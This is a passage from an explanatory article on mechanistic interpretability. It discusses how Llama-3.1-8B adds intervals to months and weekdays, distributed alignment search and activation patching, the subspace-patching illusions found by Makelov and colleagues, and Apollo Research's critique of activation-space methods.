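3. Patch a trial subspace from the second prompt into the first, and compare the network's answer with the program's.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to bring the answers closer together, leaving the network's weights unchanged.
5. Repeat the comparison on pairs not used for training.

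Suppose the variable is the starting month. The task in the first prompt is to find the month two months after April, and in the second, six months after October. If the subspace holds the starting month, patching its value from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from June to December. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network gives the answer the program predicts.

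DAS needs a hypothesis in advance, and it fits many parameters. For an eight-dimensional subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, R has 8 × 4,096 entries. For weekdays, Feucht and colleagues trained R on 3,584 pairs and tested it on 512 others, but all the pairs came from just the 70 or so different prompts the model answered correctly. Most of the prompts in the test pairs had therefore already appeared in training, so a high score alone would not be convincing.

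### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to add intervals of up to two full cycles to months, weekdays and hours, and to do ordinary sums. On the month questions, every answer was right when the starting month's number plus the interval was at most 12, but accuracy fell to 55% when the total was higher and the answer had to wrap past December. This suggests that the model doesn't simply rotate around a circle, where the step from December to January is no harder than any other.

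They used DAS at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The MLP in layer 18 of 32 (counting from zero) appears to combine the starting point with the interval. The table gives interchange accuracy for these two inputs just before that MLP and for the result just after it.

| Task | Starting point, before | Interval, before | Result, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
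| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The accuracy of patching the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points after the MLP. The lower scores for the inputs to ordinary sums suggest that the model has begun to mix the two numbers by this layer.

The researchers also looked for a circle of answers at the last token, using probes on the top five principal components. They found no reliable circle until layers 22 to 25, although DAS could already change the answer at layer 18. This suggests that the calculation doesn't use a circle of months. However, the search covered only five components, so it could have missed a circle with little variance.

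Patching between tasks gives more direct evidence. If the model adds 6 and 8 and only later converts the result to a month, it should still be able to use the sum when we patch it into a different kind of prompt. The researchers patched the subspaces that held the results of both tasks, in both directions.

Patching from "6+8=" into questions about months tended to make the model answer February, the month that 14 wraps round to. For sums of up to two cycles, the patch produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. Accuracy was at least 40% for all three cyclic tasks.

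Patching in the other direction distinguishes between the two theories. When "six months after August" is patched into an ordinary addition prompt, the model should answer 2 if it adds modulo 12, or 14 if it adds first and wraps later. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the unwrapped sum or that sum plus 100 (for example, 114 instead of 14). It never gave a month. It also gave different numbers for prompts with the same answer, such as 3 and 15 for two prompts whose answer is March. Even when the model had originally given the wrong month, the patch revealed the right sum 63% of the time. For those questions, the model seems to have added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

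The sums in month questions never exceed 36, so the patched activations may not specify the hundreds digit, which could explain the extra 100.

### Ten times the normal radius

The network's representation of the sum at layer 18 has the periods of decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained their Fourier probes on ordinary addition, and the same probes found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the activations for months, weekdays and hours. To test whether the network uses these circles, the researchers changed the sum that the circles represented. For four months after March, the sum is 7, so moving the activation to the position for 6 on every circle should change the answer from July to June.

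Let r be a point's distance from the centre of its circle. The edit for period T and new sum n′ places the point at

distance αr, angle 2πn′/T

With α = 10, the average output followed the new sum in all four tasks, but the edit pushed each point to ten times its normal distance from the centre. The edit worked for most target months when the original prompt asked for seven months after January, but largely failed when it asked for three. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these features alone may not fully override what later layers compute. The experiment shows that periodic directions can influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model normally depends on them.

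### The neurons that do the adding

The DAS subspace also helped the researchers find the neurons responsible. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of a fixed vector d to the residual stream. They measured how much of d lies in the subspace for the result of ordinary addition,

ω = |Rᵀd| / |d|

and selected the 28 neurons with ω above 0.4, about 0.2% of the layer. They chose the threshold by eye. The table shows accuracy after they set either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero, with intervals of up to one cycle.

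| Task | Unedited | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls with the sum at a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron's vector d lies mostly in the plane of the Fourier probe for that period. For a given prompt, multiplying each period-5 neuron's vector by its activation and adding the results gives a vector that points roughly to the sum modulo 5. The same holds for the other periods. Removing only the two period-2 neurons shifted probability towards neighbouring answers, so the model's output separated odd from even answers less clearly.

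Each neuron in this layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by the other. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor mainly reflects the starting point and the other mainly reflects the interval. The multiplication can therefore combine the starting point and the interval, somewhat as the Clock algorithm does. But Feucht and colleagues don't claim to have found a particular trigonometric formula in the weights.

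They studied only one model and only questions about moving forward in time. They also did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February. Keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mainly when both numbers in an ordinary sum were large, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

The same neurons matter for weekdays, but the evidence there is also weaker than for months, because it is unclear which number the model assigns to each day. The patching results fit best if Monday is 5, but the researchers got the most consistent steering when they counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They have no good explanation for this.

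### How far the two studies conflict

The experiments themselves are compatible. Engels and colleagues edited the starting day or month at its own token, mostly in early layers. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token around layer 18, after attention had brought the inputs together. The month could lie on a circle at its own token and then contribute to a decimal sum at the last token. Feucht and colleagues also found circles at the input token in Llama-3.1-8B.

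*Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) provides further evidence that the location of the edit matters. Haim and McNamee used the same month question as Engels and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Qwen. They edited activations by adding the difference between the average activations for two months or intervals. Edits at an input token worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and edits that pushed the last token towards another answer worked mainly in the last third. They did not test for decimal addition, but their result makes it unsurprising that the two teams found different structures at different places.

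The conflict is over how the model uses the circle. For Llama-3.1-8B, the unwrapped sums are strong evidence that the model does not add directly on a circle of twelve months. Engels and colleagues' tests do not show that models add this way, because they changed the starting point and did not test how the model adds to it. They also used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which may add differently from Llama-3.1-8B.

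The circle may not be redundant, either. Engels and colleagues could replace everything outside it with an average and still steer the answer, which suggests that later layers can recover the month from the circle alone. But a linear map of a 12-month circle only produces waves of period 12. The model needs a non-linear step to turn these into waves of period 2, 5 or 10, and neither team has identified that step.

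### Counting characters along a curve

Sometimes the network uses the shape found in its activations to compute its output. In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains.

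"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" found that a language model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads twist this curve so that the model can compare the count with the line width and estimate how much room is left. The model represents this estimate at right angles to an estimate of the next word's length, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

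Interventions on the activations supported this account, and the researchers also found sequences of characters that disrupted the count. This is a stronger result than showing that a curve affects the output, because the account also explains how the next step uses the curve's shape.

### Tests that pass only on familiar inputs

A subspace can pass the keep-only test because the test inputs are too limited. If we test the toy layer only on n = 0 and n = 1, its odd–even coordinate is enough to tell them apart. Keeping only that coordinate would cause no errors until we tested n = 2, where the coordinate has the same value as at n = 0.

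Dan Friedman and colleagues used clustering and PCA-like methods to simplify the vectors inside attention in transformers, on tasks that included matching nested brackets. The simplified transformers behaved like the originals on familiar inputs but not on harder ones.

The 28 addition neurons show a milder version of the problem. Feucht and colleagues tested them on six other phrasings of the cyclic questions. Removing the neurons lowered accuracy on all six, while keeping only those neurons left accuracy about the same or higher on four. But on a question about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39% in the unedited model, 20% with only the 28 neurons and 23% without them. The neurons contribute to that answer but are not enough to produce it on their own.

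### A patch that opens an unused route

Patching can also create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) explains how. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons, with activations (1, 1) on input A and (1, −1) on input B, and later layers read only the first neuron.

Only the first neuron can affect the output, but only the second differs between A and B. Patching either neuron, or both, from A into B therefore leaves the output unchanged. Patching only along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 has a different result. Input B has no component in that direction and A has a component of √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B's activations, changing them from (1, −1) to (2, 0). The first neuron goes from 1 to 2, so the output changes.

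The patch has used a difference in a direction that doesn't affect the output to activate a dormant direction, which could affect the output but didn't vary on the data. A researcher might conclude that the diagonal direction normally carries the information that distinguishes A from B, even though the network doesn't use that information here.

Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 Small. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work showed that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name to heads in layers 9 to 11. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for this signal along a single direction, first in the MLP of layer 8 and then in the residual stream. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the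 two names. In the table, a reduction above 100% means that, after patching, the model usually scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

| Patched part | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
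| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the right name's lead, but patching one direction inside it cut the lead by almost half. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, the effect remained after the corresponding check. Patching a direction they derived from the later heads' attention, without DAS, also reduced the lead by 111.5%.

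MLP layers are especially vulnerable because they are usually about four times as wide as the residual stream. Their output weights therefore map at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activation space to zero, so DAS can use many differences between activations that have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, although patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also proved that such a patch corresponds to a simple permanent change in the MLP's weights. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact through a layer that doesn't store it.

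Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that even a sensible explanation can meet this definition of an illusion. They also argued that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The two-neuron example shows how the first objection can hold. Suppose the neurons store two quantities, f and g, as (f + g, f − g), and the network outputs f + g. Input A has f = 1 and g = 0, which gives (1, 1). Input B has f = 0 and g = 1, which gives (1, −1). Applying the same diagonal patch to B changes f to 1 and leaves g at 1. The activations become (2, 0) and the output becomes 2, which is correct when f and g are both 1. The patch still combines a direction that doesn't affect the output with one that doesn't vary between the two inputs, but here it correctly changes one variable.

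We can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the network ever reaches (2, 0) on real inputs, without patching. In the first case, if the first neuron always equals 1 on real inputs, only the patch can produce (2, 0). In the second, the network reaches it whenever f and g are both 1. A good test therefore checks the output and also compares patched activations with natural ones.

Makelov and colleagues recommend applying subspace patching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and using further evidence about how later components read the subspace. Feucht and colleagues' patching follows much of this advice, since they patched the residual stream, tested transfer between tasks and traced the result to particular neurons. Their steering at ten times the normal radius is more open to the objection, because it moves activations far outside their usual range.

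### Features of the activations and features of the network

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more broadly that methods such as PCA and SAEs may find features of the activations instead of features of the model. These methods look for structure in the activations of one layer, but the network's computation may divide those activations differently.

For example, suppose an MLP approximates x² with ten ReLU neurons, and the next layer uses only one combination of them. The activations also vary in other directions, which are by-products of the calculation. A method that analyzes only the activations cannot determine which direction the next layer uses.

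The first principal component can be a direction the network doesn't use, as an example with two neurons shows. Let the activations be ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the output be their sum, |x|. The first principal component is the difference between the neurons, which is proportional to x and has 80% of the variance. The direction the network uses has the other 20%. Keeping only the first component would preserve the sign of x, which doesn't affect the output. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations would identify the direction the network uses, because it is (1, 1) for every input.

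Apollo Research gives two other examples that apply to the search for circles and features. If the inputs all lie on a complicated curve, the activations can show a version of that curve even if the network treats the input coordinates as unrelated. And if a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, later layers might read colour and shape separately or respond to each of the four combinations. The activations are compatible with both possibilities, so neither PCA nor an SAE can determine which is right.

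Other researchers have replied that ablation and steering can already show whether a feature matters. This answers the example of the unused curve well, but it answers the other examples less completely, because editing a direction that only partly overlaps with the right one can also change the output in the expected way.

Another reply is that a description in human concepts can be useful even if the network divides those concepts differently. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" features, a researcher can still learn that the model represents red and then examine how both features affect later layers. Apollo Research responds that individual neurons also contain all the information, so if researchers need the later layers to find the right features, studying one layer's activations is not enough.

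The weekday circle in Mistral 7B is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument. Engels and colleagues found one version of the circle by applying PCA to a group of SAE features from layer 8, without using later computation to choose the plane. They compared this plane with a probe trained on the weekday task at the same layer. A successful edit lowers the original answer's logit relative to the new answer's. In layer 8, the average change in this difference was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the probe. In layer 6, the same SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the same probe gave only 0.03. The plane found from activations alone therefore transferred between these layers better than the one fitted to the task.

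To reduce the risk of choosing the wrong features, Apollo Research suggests using gradients, activations from several layers, or the weights themselves. DAS also uses later computation, but it can only look for variables the researcher has already thought of. Searching the activations can suggest variables no one had in mind, including ones the network doesn't use.
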